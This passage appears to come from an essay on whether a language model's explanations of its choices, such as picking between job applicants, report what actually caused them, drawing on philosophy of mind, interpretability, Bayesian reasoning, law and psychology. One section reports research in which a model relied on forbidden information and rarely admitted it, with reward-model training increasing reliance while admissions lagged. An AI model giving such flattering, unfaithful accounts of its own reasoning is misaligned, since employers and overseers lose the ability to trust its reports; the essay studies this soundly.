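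Ramsey and colleagues also used the differences between Networks A and B to support a second argument. They argued that countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur, yet have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, the study of the mind through neural networks, reports contrary evidence from Laakso and Cottrell, who found that networks with different structures develop strongly similar patterns of activation when trained on the same task. Nicholas Shea proposes to identify representations by how these patterns cluster, which would allow comparisons between networks that are wired differently.

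### Reasons as patterns in behaviour

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) doubts that beliefs have to be separate things inside the head. He starts with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot would describe any such picture, but if a shorter description exists, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions", the picture contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it. On his view, beliefs and desires are real because attributing them lets us predict behaviour with far less work than tracking every neuron.

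This applies to a model's choices. Suppose a model has chosen between 100 pairs of applicants. Recording the choices one by one takes 100 bits, or yes-or-no answers. If the rule "it picks the applicant with more leadership experience" correctly predicts 90 of them, anyone who has the applications can reconstruct all 100 from the rule and a list of the ten exceptions. Listing the exceptions takes about 44 bits, so the rule captures a real pattern.

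Dennett also argues that such patterns have causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does. Changing the meaning changes the size of the crowd, which is the usual test of a cause.

But more than one pattern can fit the same behaviour. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella. They usually predict the same behaviour. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones, and each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett thinks that if neither can find anything in those failures that would improve his account, no deeper fact makes one account rather than the other the true description of Ella's beliefs.

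The rules "it picks the applicant with more leadership experience" and "it picks the applicant with longer service" might fit the model's 100 choices equally well, each with a different set of ten exceptions. If applicant A has both more leadership experience and longer service, both rules predict that the model will pick A. An employer could try to separate the rules by testing the model on new applicants who have only one of the two merits, but if both rules kept predicting its choices equally well, Dennett would say that neither merit was the real reason.

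This account explains what a model generally favours better than it explains a single choice. Any sensible interpretation of Alice includes both of her desires, but it doesn't settle which one made her go to the office. Dennett grants that details from the moments before an act could favour one interpretation over another, but he says that looking at them means giving up describing someone in terms of beliefs and desires. Interpretability researchers can look at such details in a model. If leadership and length of service have different patterns of activations, changing each in turn could distinguish between two reasons that fit the behaviour equally well.

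### Thousands of explanations for one network

Looking inside a system may also turn up too many answers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR. A system could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

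The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. First, they listed every circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to output, and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then worked out every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that matched its steps. A match was perfect if changing a step and changing the matching neurons always had the same effect on the output. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

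Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, and wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

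The first method, however, finds circuits that *could* do the job alone, which may not be the ones that did it in the intact network. Alice likewise had two desires that could each have led her to go to the office, regardless of which actually did or whether something else did. The second method is harder to dismiss because it intervenes on the whole network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough.

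Rival accounts of a mechanism can also give the same reason for its output. Any working explanation of the XOR network has to make the output depend on both inputs, whatever the intermediate steps. Similarly, two accounts of a hiring model could assign different roles to its neurons while both showing that A's leadership experience raised A's score. The model's reason would be ambiguous only if accounts that passed every test differed about it, for example if the network classified A as a good leader in one and as senior in another.

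### When either merit would have been enough

Even when the mechanism is fully known, it can be unclear which reason produced the choice. Suppose A has led teams and has a relevant degree, and the model picks A if A has at least one of these merits. Deleting either merit changes nothing, because the other is enough, but deleting both would make the model pick B. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Neither merit passes a but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause only if the choice would have been different without it.

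One popular remedy is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate a factor's Shapley value, one adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that this factor makes when its turn comes. Let v be 1 if the model picks A and 0 if it picks B. With two merits there are two orders, so

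value of leadership = ½[v(leadership) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(degree)]

If either merit is enough, the value of leadership is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. By symmetry the degree also gets ½, which seems fair. But if the model picks A only when A has *both* merits, the value of leadership is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0), which is again ½. The scores are identical, although only in the first case would the model still have picked A without the leadership experience.

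The table adds a case in which leadership decides the matter and the degree counts only if leadership is missing.

| How the model chooses | Both merits | Leadership only | Degree only | Neither | But-for causes when A has both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either merit is enough | A | A | A | B | None | ½ and ½ |
| Both merits are necessary | A | B | B | B | Both | ½ and ½ |
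| Leadership decides, with the degree as a backup | A | A | A | B | None | ½ and ½ |

An employer who wants to know whether B ever had a chance should therefore look at all four combinations, not only the scores. The first two rows also differ in the value of v(both) − v(leadership) − v(degree) + v(neither), which is −1 when either merit is enough and +1 when both are necessary.

No test that only edits the applications and records the choice can separate the first row from the third, because the model's choices in the two rows match in every column. The third row is Alice's case, in which one reason produces the choice and the other would produce it if the first were absent. Distinguishing it from the first row requires access to the network. Suppose the signal for leadership raises A's score and also blocks the signal for the degree. Researchers could cut the route from leadership to the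 score but leave the block in place. A would then lose, whereas in the first row A would still win because of the degree. So there can be a fact about which of two sufficient reasons produced a choice even when it can't be determined from the model's choices.

### Choices that depend on a random draw

Randomness raises a different difficulty. Suppose a model answers with a single letter, and its scores give A an 80% chance and B a 20% chance. A program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "A" if the number is below 0.8. On this run, it outputs "A".

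The network's activations up to that point are the same on the runs that end in "A" and the runs that end in "B", so nothing in the network can explain why it was A *rather than B* this time. Only the random draw can, and the draw is not a reason to prefer either candidate. The network can explain why A had an 80% chance. If A's leadership experience raised that chance from 50%, it is part of why A was likely to win, but it had the same effect on the runs that B won. A model that answers "B" and then explains its choice by citing B's long service may be giving a reason that lowered A's chances somewhat, but not the reason B won.

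The draw can also show whether a factor made the difference on a particular run. In the invented figures used earlier, A wins 80% of runs when listed first and 40% when listed second. A draw below 0.4 therefore means A wins in either order, and a draw between 0.4 and 0.8 means A wins only when listed first. If the employer had a record of the draw, they could tell whether the order decided this win.

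This becomes less clear when a model writes out reasoning before it answers, because the program makes a draw for every token. Swapping the applications may change an early word and therefore the rest of the text, after which reusing the same random numbers means little. The reasoning can also make two runs differ in more than luck. If a draw leads the model to write that the job is mainly about managing people, that sentence may influence its choice. Leadership could then explain why A won, even though it came up by chance.

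The 80% also doesn't measure how convinced the model is. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that the probability of a token can't simply be read as a degree of belief in a proposition. A setting called temperature can move the probabilities from the same scores towards an even split or near certainty without changing what the model has computed about the applicants. If the program always takes the top-scoring token, it chooses A every time.

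### No reason, several reasons or several levels

These difficulties support three conclusions, and people who say there is "no fact of the matter" about a model's reasons can mean any of them.

One possibility is that no reason produced the choice. This would be true if no state in the model both represented a merit, such as leadership, and had its own effect on the choice. If the two applicants were equally matched and the draw decided between them, there would also be no reason why the model chose A over B. The experiments on features count against the claim that networks generally lack such states, but a model may still make some choices without one. "A has led teams" would then be a false account of the choice, as would an account that cited any other merit.

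Another possibility is that several reasons produced the choice. This is overdetermination, and there is still a fact about which reasons produced the choice. If A's leadership experience and degree were each enough and both took effect, "I picked A because A has led teams" is true but incomplete. An employer who heard only that might wrongly infer that B would have won if A had never led a team.

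The last is that the answer depends on the level of description. Egan argues that a belief can be a distinct cause in ordinary psychology without matching any distinct item in a theory of networks. Similarly, she says, a geneticist can correctly say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if the laws of biochemistry never single out the structure that makes up the gene. The example is not ideal, because biologists have traced the disease to a very distinct structure, a change in one letter of DNA. But the general point stands, so "leadership raised A's score" and a long description of activations can both be true.

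Appeals to levels can't reconcile every pair of explanations. The rival accounts that Méloux and colleagues found are at the same level and contradict each other about what the network computes. The researchers mention two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and ask whether explanations of networks might remain underdetermined in the same way. One response is to require only that an explanation predict the network's behavior and help to control it. Such an explanation might satisfy an employer who wants to know how to get a different result, but it would not show which of two motivating reasons the model acted on.

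### Whether the argument would also count against brains

Human brains are networks too, and Egan remarks that beliefs and desires presumably don't correspond to functionally discrete structures in the nervous system. If distributed storage were enough to show that a language model never acts on one reason rather than another, it would presumably show the same about Alice.

David Chalmers made a similar reply in a related debate described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that neural networks can't explain why anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Chalmers answered that their argument proved too much, because it would apply to every neural network, including the brain, and people plainly have this ability.

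Ramsey and colleagues would not accept this as a refutation, because their argument was about human beliefs from the start. They would say that if brains store information as Network A does, people are wrong to think they have beliefs. Critics often reply that these networks only pass signals forward from input to output and are too weak to explain even short-term memory, so they are poor evidence about brains. This reply does not directly show that language models have separable states, which would need its own evidence.

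The comparison therefore shows that anyone who denies that language models have reasons needs a ground that doesn't apply equally to people, such as Graff's claim that AI systems lack the concerns that make a decision intelligible. It doesn't show that models do have reasons. The two cases also differ in how hard they are to investigate. Nobody can return Alice to the moment before she set out, remove her wish to send e-mail and see whether she still goes to the office, but researchers with access to a model's activations can attempt the equivalent test as many times as they like.

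## What a good-sounding justification is evidence of

Researchers with access to a model's activations can remove its representation of a possible reason and see whether its choice changes. An employer who uses a commercial model to choose between job candidates usually has only the model's explanation, such as "Candidate A has more leadership experience". If that explanation makes sense and A's application confirms it, how much more confident should the employer be that leadership experience led the model to choose A?

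### Comparing two rates

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability for calculating how far evidence should change a belief. It requires three numbers: how probable the belief was beforehand, how often the evidence would appear if the belief were true, and how often if it were false. The figures used here to illustrate it are invented.

Suppose the employer starts with a 30% probability that leadership helped to produce the choice. If it did, the model gives a good justification citing leadership 95% of the time. If it did not, the model gives an equally good one 90% of the time, because A's experience is in the application and is an obvious thing to mention.

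In 1,000 such cases, leadership is operative in 300, and the model gives the justification in 285 of them. It also gives the justification in 630 of the other 700. Leadership was therefore operative in 285 of the 915 cases with the justification, or 31%. As a formula,

P(operative, given the justification) = (0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

The justification has raised the probability by one percentage point. A more eloquent one would not raise it further, because the change depends on the ratio between the two rates, 95% and 90%, which is close to 1.

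Now suppose the employer thinks there is a 30% probability that the order of the applications influenced the choice, and the model volunteers, "I favoured the first name listed". Suppose also that the model makes this admission in 10% of cases where it is true and 1% of cases where it is false. In 1,000 cases, that gives 30 true admissions and 7 false ones, so the probability rises from 30% to 81%. The admission gives the employer no reason to invite A, but it is much better evidence of what produced the choice.

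The employer can't infer much from an explanation that doesn't mention the order's effect, though. This model's explanations omit the effect in 90% of the cases in which the order did matter, so the omission lowers the probability that it mattered only from 30% to 28%.

Justifications can still be useful evidence. If a model cited leadership in only 20% of the cases where leadership wasn't the real reason for its choice, the same answer would raise the probability that leadership was the real reason from 30% to 67%. The employer therefore needs to know how often the model would give this justification when something else produced the choice.

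### How training brings the rates together

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Like the raters, it is normally given only the text, so training on its scores can make good justifications more common whether or not the stated reason was operative. If training raised the rate of good-sounding justifications from 70% to 95% when the stated reason was operative, and from 40% to 90% when it was not, such a justification would become weaker evidence. It would raise a 30% probability that the reason was operative to about 31%, compared with 43% at the earlier rates.

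Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, show how this kind of scoring can also discourage admissions. They gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 maths problems with their solutions and an instruction not to use them. The model's accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher than when the prompts contained unrelated solutions, but the share of answers that acknowledged using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points. Among correct answers, a reward model gave higher scores to those that didn't admit using the solutions.

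The researchers then trained the model on the preferences of two reward models, using the maths problems and a task about gender stereotypes. In seven of eight comparisons, the model relied more on the forbidden information after training, while its admissions of using it rose by less or fell. These were small models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the instruction meant that admitting to using the information was also admitting to disobedience. But when an explanation comes after the choice, a rater who sees only the text is still unable to see what the choice was based on.

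A penalty on admissions doesn't necessarily make them less credible. If it cut both true and false admissions tenfold, true ones from 10% to 1% and false ones from 1% to 0.1%, an admission would still raise a 30% probability to 81%, but the employer would hardly ever see one.

Developers can also use training to separate the rates. Ferreira and colleagues told the reward model whether removing the forbidden information changed the answer, and this reduced misleading explanations. Ordinary training may sometimes make explanations more faithful too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* examined successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 and found signs that faithfulness may increase during the later stages of training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes research in which rewarding correct outcomes made written reasoning more faithful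 at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

### Answers that carry more information

Specific details in an answer are more useful when they concern the choice itself and would be hard to get right by accident. An example is the claim that A's leadership outweighed B's degree but would not have done so if A had led a team for less than two years. "A led a team of twelve for six years" is less informative because the model could have taken it from the application, whatever had produced the choice.

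The prediction in that answer will probably fail if the stated reason did not affect the choice. The employer can test it by changing A's six years to one and running the model again. Models often misjudge at what point their own choices would change, so the evidence is the result of the test, not the model's willingness to make the prediction. "A stronger candidate would have won" is almost useless as a test, because it would be true of nearly any way of choosing.

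Explanations written after a choice can help people make such predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people and two judge models a yes-or-no question and a language model's answer, then asked how that model would answer an altered question. Both people and judge models did better when they also read the model's explanation. For the weaker judge, explanations written after the answer raised accuracy by an average of 31.5 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 30.2. For the stronger judge, the gains were 15.6 and 14.9 points. The judges could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from guessing more often.

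An admission against interest is informative when the speaker would be unlikely to make it falsely. For a language model, the relevant "interest" is whatever its training rewarded, such as appearing fair and competent. Asking "You just picked the first one, didn't you?" can make an admission uninformative, because a model trained to be agreeable may say yes whether or not it did.

The table compares these kinds of evidence, again using invented rates. In each row, the employer starts out 30% confident that the factor influenced the choice.

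| What the employer observes | Rate if the factor was operative | Rate if it was not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good justification citing the factor | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| An unprompted, unflattering admission | 10% | 1% | 81% |
| The same admission after a leading question | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| A risky prediction that succeeds | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| A risky prediction that fails | 20% | 80% | 10% |

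### Ruling out a mere rationalizer

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a standard for deciding when an account of a choice deserves to be called an explanation. The paper concerns language models' accounts of *human* decisions, but much of the argument also applies to their accounts of their own. Wang arranges three claims as a ladder, each needing stronger evidence than the one before:

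- Decision prediction: the model captures patterns in what people choose. Accuracy on new choices supports this claim.
- Rationale generation: the model writes coherent and plausible accounts of choices. Readers' judgements support this claim.
- Decision explanation: the model's account tracks what generated or shaped the decision. This claim needs evidence that a mere rationalizer could not also produce.

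A system could achieve the first two without the third. One part could predict choices from correlations, and another could write a persuasive paragraph about whatever the first part predicted.

Wang's main example is a model that predicts which gambles people will accept and explains their choices by loss aversion. People might instead dislike risk in general, which could lead to the same choices. Wang suggests changing the point from which people measure gains and losses. For instance, in one version a researcher could hand someone $100 and offer a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100. In a second version, the researcher could offer a choice between $100 for certain and a coin toss for $210 or nothing. The possible final amounts are identical, but only the first version presents one of them as a loss. Someone who particularly dislikes losses may refuse the toss in the first version and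 accept it in the second, whereas someone who cares only about the final amounts should choose the same way in both.

Researchers also have to consider what kind of rationalizer could have passed their test. It might write its reasons after learning the choice, repeat familiar psychological theories, or have learned to write whatever judges find most plausible. Wang suggests withholding or swapping the outcome to see whether the account still matches the decision. A study should rule out the kinds of rationalizer its design makes likely, but it doesn't have to rule out every conceivable one.

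In the example of the two applicants, a simple rationalizer would be a second model that reads both applications, learns that the first model chose A, and explains why. If the second model's explanation is as convincing and as useful for prediction as the first model's, neither quality shows that the first model reported its own reason.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared models' explanations of their own answers with other models' explanations of the same answers. Explanations from models in other families achieved between 88% and 95% of the original explanations' score for helping other models predict behaviour, so most of the benefit didn't require a model to explain itself. Self-explanations had an advantage in all five families of models, but it was small, at 1.7 to 4.3 points on a scale where 100 means perfect prediction. This comparison may understate what the explanations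 reveal about reasons, since models that gave the same answer may have done so for the same reasons.

One objection to Wang's standard is that people's reports of their reasons are also selective and sometimes invented afterwards. Wang replies that psychologists don't take those reports at face value either, and judge their worth as data by how researchers obtained and checked them.

### What a justification is good for

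Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrived at a claim (discovery) from what supports it (justification). A mathematician might get the idea for a proof from a dream or a mistaken analogy. If every step follows, the theorem is true, and readers can check the steps without knowing where the idea came from.

The same applies to other results that people can check directly. In Chacón Sartori's experiments on making software run faster, 72% of a model's changes succeeded, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measured effects. A programmer who only wants a faster program can time it and keep the changes that work.

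A model's hiring recommendation is harder to check than a proof because the justification may leave out something important. The employer can confirm that candidate A has led teams, but must also consider candidate B's merits that the model did not mention. If the employer does both, "A has led teams" can be a good reason to invite A even if it had nothing to do with the model's choice.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using self-explanations in this way, as arguments for people to evaluate. For instance, a medical model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and let a doctor decide. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These two positions are compatible only if the second is about actions that depend on how the model works. A doctor can act on sound evidence about a patient regardless of why the model mentioned it, but an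 engineer who tries to fix the model using a false account of its errors may change the wrong thing.

Readers also need arguments that help them tell good answers from bad ones, and these may not be the arguments they like best. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a person or an AI had written short online posts. Without help, people were right about 50.2% of the time. With explanations from five comparison methods, one of which trained a model on human preferences, accuracy was between 51.2% and 55.2%. It rose to 63.8% with explanations from a model that was trained on records of people's decisions to lead them to the correct answer.

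The less helpful explanations tended to point out signs of human authorship whether a human or an AI had written the post. For AI-written posts, fewer than 40% of them pointed to signs of AI, compared with 81.4% of the explanations trained for correct decisions. The less helpful explanations were poor evidence about the posts, just as the leadership answer is poor evidence about the model's choice, because readers would see much the same explanation whatever the truth was.

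Even a sound justification does not show how the system will act in other cases. Suppose a model always picks the first of two applicants, and every applicant has some relevant merit. It could make 200 choices and give a true and relevant justification for each. An employer who checked the justifications one by one might find nothing wrong, although no applicant listed second could have been chosen. To decide whether to use the model for the next vacancy, the employer needs to know what causes its choices.

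### Reasons that come too late for a court

American courts sometimes accept a good reason no matter who thought of it, and sometimes insist on the reason the decision-maker gave. An appeals court upholds a lower court's judgment if the result is correct, even when the lower court's reasoning was wrong. But according to Stack's *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007), a court may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted.

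The rule comes from *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A utility company's managers had bought shares in it while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders, because it thought established court decisions forbade such purchases. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't forbid them. The Commission then argued that its experience of reorganisations justified the order, since managers have so much control over the process. The Court refused to uphold the order on that basis, judging it "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

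The Court was concerned with who has the authority to decide, not whether officials had described their own thinking accurately. An appeals court can supply a missing legal argument, but it cannot make a policy judgement that Congress assigned to an agency. In dissent, Justice Hugo Black complained that the Court was sending the case back just so the Commission could revise its wording. The Commission then reached the same result with a new rationale, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

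An agency can also give a false reason at the time it acts, which the Chenery rule alone would not expose. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Ross said the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But according to Justia's summary of the case, he had taken steps to add the question within a week of taking office, with no concern for that law, and his staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data first.

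The Court sent the decision back to the department. It recognised, in a passage quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019), that agencies typically have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, but here the only stated reason seemed contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that accepting contrived reasons "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise", Courthouse News reports. Justice Clarence Thomas and two colleagues disagreed. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in a note on the ruling, describes the stated reason as "reasonable and reasonably explained". The evidence against that reason came from records of what officials had done before they settled on it.

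## How giving reasons binds people to them

A reason someone gives after a choice can affect what they do next. Suppose a manager picks applicant A because A's application came first, then tells her colleagues that she picked A for leadership experience. This explanation is false, but her colleagues will now expect her to look for leadership experience in the next applicant, and she may expect it of herself. If she does, her implied claim that she values leadership experience when hiring will have become true, partly because of what she said. Some philosophers therefore treat statements about one's own mind as commitments as well as reports.

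### Making up one's mind

If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather, not about yourself. The philosopher Richard Moran based his account of self-knowledge on this observation in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Strijbos and de Bruin explain in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015) that, on Moran's account, a person treats the question of whether she believes something as the question of whether it is true. By answering, she makes up her mind and takes responsibility for the result, which Moran calls avowing the belief. She has authority over her beliefs because they are hers to settle (in Moran's words, "it is his business what he thinks about something"), not because she observes them better than anyone else could.

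A person can answer some "why" questions the same way. When asked why she prefers A, the manager can consider what favours A and endorse it. The blog post *Authoring choices and constructing the self* describes Moran's view that giving our best reasons for an attitude contributes to a kind of self-knowledge called authorship.

But "Why did you pick A?" is about the past. Although the manager can decide now whether leadership experience is a good reason to prefer A, she can't change what led her to pick A this morning.

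Strijbos and de Bruin raise a further problem. Avowing something may not change how a person acts. In their example, a parent concludes that time with the children matters more than promotion, but keeps working late. Each time the parent's spouse complains, the parent thinks it over and sincerely reaches the same conclusion. Eventually the spouse stops listening and wants the parent to deal with whatever keeps causing the late nights. Moran thinks people who manage their own attitudes in this indirect way treat themselves as objects to manipulate. Strijbos and de Bruin reply that it depends on the method and the motive. Someone who calls a friend because she has good reason to want to feel better is still exercising rational control over herself.

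### Living up to a stated reason

The philosopher Victoria McGeer gives more weight to what happens after a person has spoken. On her account, people speak with authority about their own minds to the extent that they live up to the expectations their words create. They can do this by deliberating, but they also know that deliberation is fragile, so they use reminders, form habits and avoid situations where they judge badly. McGeer calls this self-regulation.

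Her account belongs to a wider view of how people ascribe beliefs and desires. In *First-person Folk Psychology*, De Bruin explains that supporters of "mindshaping" think people do this mainly to regulate minds, not to read them. A father who tells his son "you don't want to hurt your sister" may be teaching the boy what to want. Whether the statement succeeds then depends partly on what the boy does later.

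Strijbos and de Bruin apply this to the shopper who chose stockings because of their position but said she chose them for their knit. They imagine that the pairs really did differ and that she afterwards buys only stockings with that knit and recommends them to friends. They argue that by doing so she makes it true that she prefers the knit, and earns authority over that claim from then on.

They accept that position still caused the original choice. The shopper could make "I like this knit" true by acting on it, because it was about a preference. But "I chose this pair for its knit" was about the cause of her choice, which nothing she does later can change. If the interviewer had arranged the pairs differently that day, she would have chosen a different pair, however loyal she has been to the knit since.

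Strijbos and de Bruin also suggest that we might credit her with having judged the knit superior during the experiment, though on the wrong evidence. Her later purchases only weakly support this, because she would have bought the same stockings if she had noticed the knit only when the interviewer asked her to explain her choice.

The difference matters most to the people affected by the original choice. Frank, who hired Arno over Maureen believing that Arno typed faster, could start giving every applicant a timed typing test. He would then be hiring on typing speed, but Maureen would still have lost the job to a bias, and she would not learn that from his new practice.

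On the mindshaping view, a self-explanation can also fail if the speaker never acts on it. Strijbos and de Bruin's clearest cases are patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, who invent accounts of what they have done and are unable to live up to them. Because they don't realise they are ill, they don't keep journals or ask other people to help them remember.

### Choosing the rejected face again

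Psychologists have long reported a choice-supportive bias, in which people favour an option more because they have already chosen it. In the standard experiment, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Usually the rating of the chosen item goes up and that of the rejected one goes down.

Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that choosing may play no part in moving the scores apart. Ratings are imprecise, so someone who gives two paintings the same score may slightly prefer one of them. She will tend to choose that painting and to score it higher the next time. When Chen and Risen collected both sets of ratings *before* the choice, the scores moved apart in the same way.

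A secret swap avoids the problem because the experimenter controls which option people think they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked 40 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs, and secretly swapped the chosen face for the other in three of them. Participants explained their choices for these three pairs and three unswapped ones, rating both faces after each explanation. They then chose again from all 15 pairs, with no swaps.

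Participants switched to the face they had first rejected in 7% of cases without a swap and 43% of cases with one. The 43% includes the third of swaps that participants noticed at the time or claimed afterwards to have noticed. Excluding those, the figure was 56%. At the end, participants rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. On average, they rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points above the one they had rejected if there had been no swap, and 0.2 points above it if there had been one.

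People had also spent longer looking at the swapped-in face, and familiarity alone can make a face more attractive. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 40 new participants and no ratings. Half went through the swap procedure and changed their choice in 38% of swapped cases and 17% of unswapped ones. The other half held a face for ten seconds, knowing whether they had chosen or rejected it. After holding the rejected face, they changed their choice 22% of the time. The difference between 38% and 22% is barely statistically significant, but it suggests that extra viewing time can't explain the whole effect.

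Johansson and colleagues measured all this within one session. They note that they couldn't separate the effect of believing one had made a choice from the effect of explaining it, because everyone who received a swapped face also explained choosing it.

### Arguing for a political answer one did not give

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) separated the effects of false beliefs from those of confabulation and followed people for longer. They note that an earlier study of faces, by Taya and colleagues, found a change in preferences soon after a swap but none a week later.

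In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements about current issues in Swedish politics, such as whether the state should take schools back from local authorities. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half only read out each statement and said where they stood, while the others also had to explain why. Participants could correct any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. A few minutes later they rated the same statements on paper, and about a week later they did so again.

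The table shows how far opinions moved from the original answer towards the false one, on a 100-point scale. The figures are rounded sums of the coefficients that Strandberg and colleagues estimated from both experiments together.

| What the participant did with the false answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it, without having to give reasons | 3 | 2 |
| Corrected it, when asked for reasons | 4 | 2 |
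| Accepted it, without having to give reasons | 20 | 11 |
| Accepted it and argued for it | 30 | 20 |

Many of these shifts crossed the middle of the scale. In the first experiment, 73% of accepted answers were on the other side minutes later, and 41% were still there after a week. In the second, the figures were 67% and 47%. When the tablet had not altered an answer, between 11% and 17% crossed the middle.

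Arguing for an accepted answer was associated with about 10 extra points of movement minutes after the argument (the researchers' 95% interval is about 3 to 16 points). The extra movement was still there a week later.

But the comparison isn't perfectly fair, because participants decided which false answers to accept, even though the researchers chose at random who had to give reasons. Those who had to give reasons corrected about 10 percentage points more of the false answers, so they may have held weaker opinions on the ones they accepted, and weaker opinions are easier to move. Across all the altered answers, including corrected ones, having to give reasons added only about 3 points in each experiment, and neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Asking for reasons may have pushed people further when they missed the change while also helping some people catch it.

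The estimates that include every altered answer are the safest guide to the effect of the false feedback, because they don't depend on what people noticed. Compared with unaltered answers, altered ones moved about 12 or 13 points within minutes. A week later the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

Among people who accepted the false answer, how long they spoke made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that each further argument strengthens the new opinion. It may matter only that they took up the position and defended it at all.

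Strandberg and colleagues can't say whether people had changed their minds or were keeping to what they had told the experimenter, because everyone stated their position aloud, with no private group for comparison. If giving a reason partly commits a person to it, the ambiguity is more than a flaw in the experiment, since people who felt bound by their words would have answered in much the same way as people who had changed their minds.

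### Learning from one's own habits

People let invented reasons change their opinions, which is puzzling. They rate a lottery ticket's chances higher once they have bought it, even though buying a ticket on a whim is no evidence that it will win. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that adopting invented reasons is useful on average. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms, which do not work by weighing beliefs and desires. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so the behaviour often suits the world better than people could explain. By asking what would have made the behaviour sensible, and then believing the answer, people can turn some of what makes it suitable into beliefs and desires they can reason with.

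Cushman's main example of a norm is a food taboo in Fiji, where women avoid certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden kinds are toxic and especially risky for babies. Suppose a mother avoids them only because everyone else does, then asks herself why and decides that they must be dangerous. Her explanation of her behaviour is false, because no thought of danger had influenced her. But her belief that the food is dangerous is probably true, and she can use it to decide things the taboo doesn't cover, such as whether to give the food to someone who is ill. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction".

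An invented example shows when the inference works. Suppose 20 of 100 kinds of seafood are harmful, and the taboo covers 10 of the harmful kinds and 4 of the 80 harmless ones. Before considering the taboo, the mother should give any one kind a 20% chance of being harmful. For a forbidden kind, the chance is 10 in 14, or 71%. If the taboo instead covered 2 harmful kinds and 8 harmless ones, the chance would still be 20%, and she would learn nothing by rationalizing the taboo.

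A habit of choosing whichever application comes first is like the second taboo. If the order is random, the manager's choice of A is no evidence that A is better, and any new belief she forms about A's merits by explaining the choice is unfounded. Cushman allows that people may discount an action they can easily see was a mistake, such as jumping away from a rubber snake. But the manager doesn't know that the order influenced her, so nothing prompts her to discount her choice.

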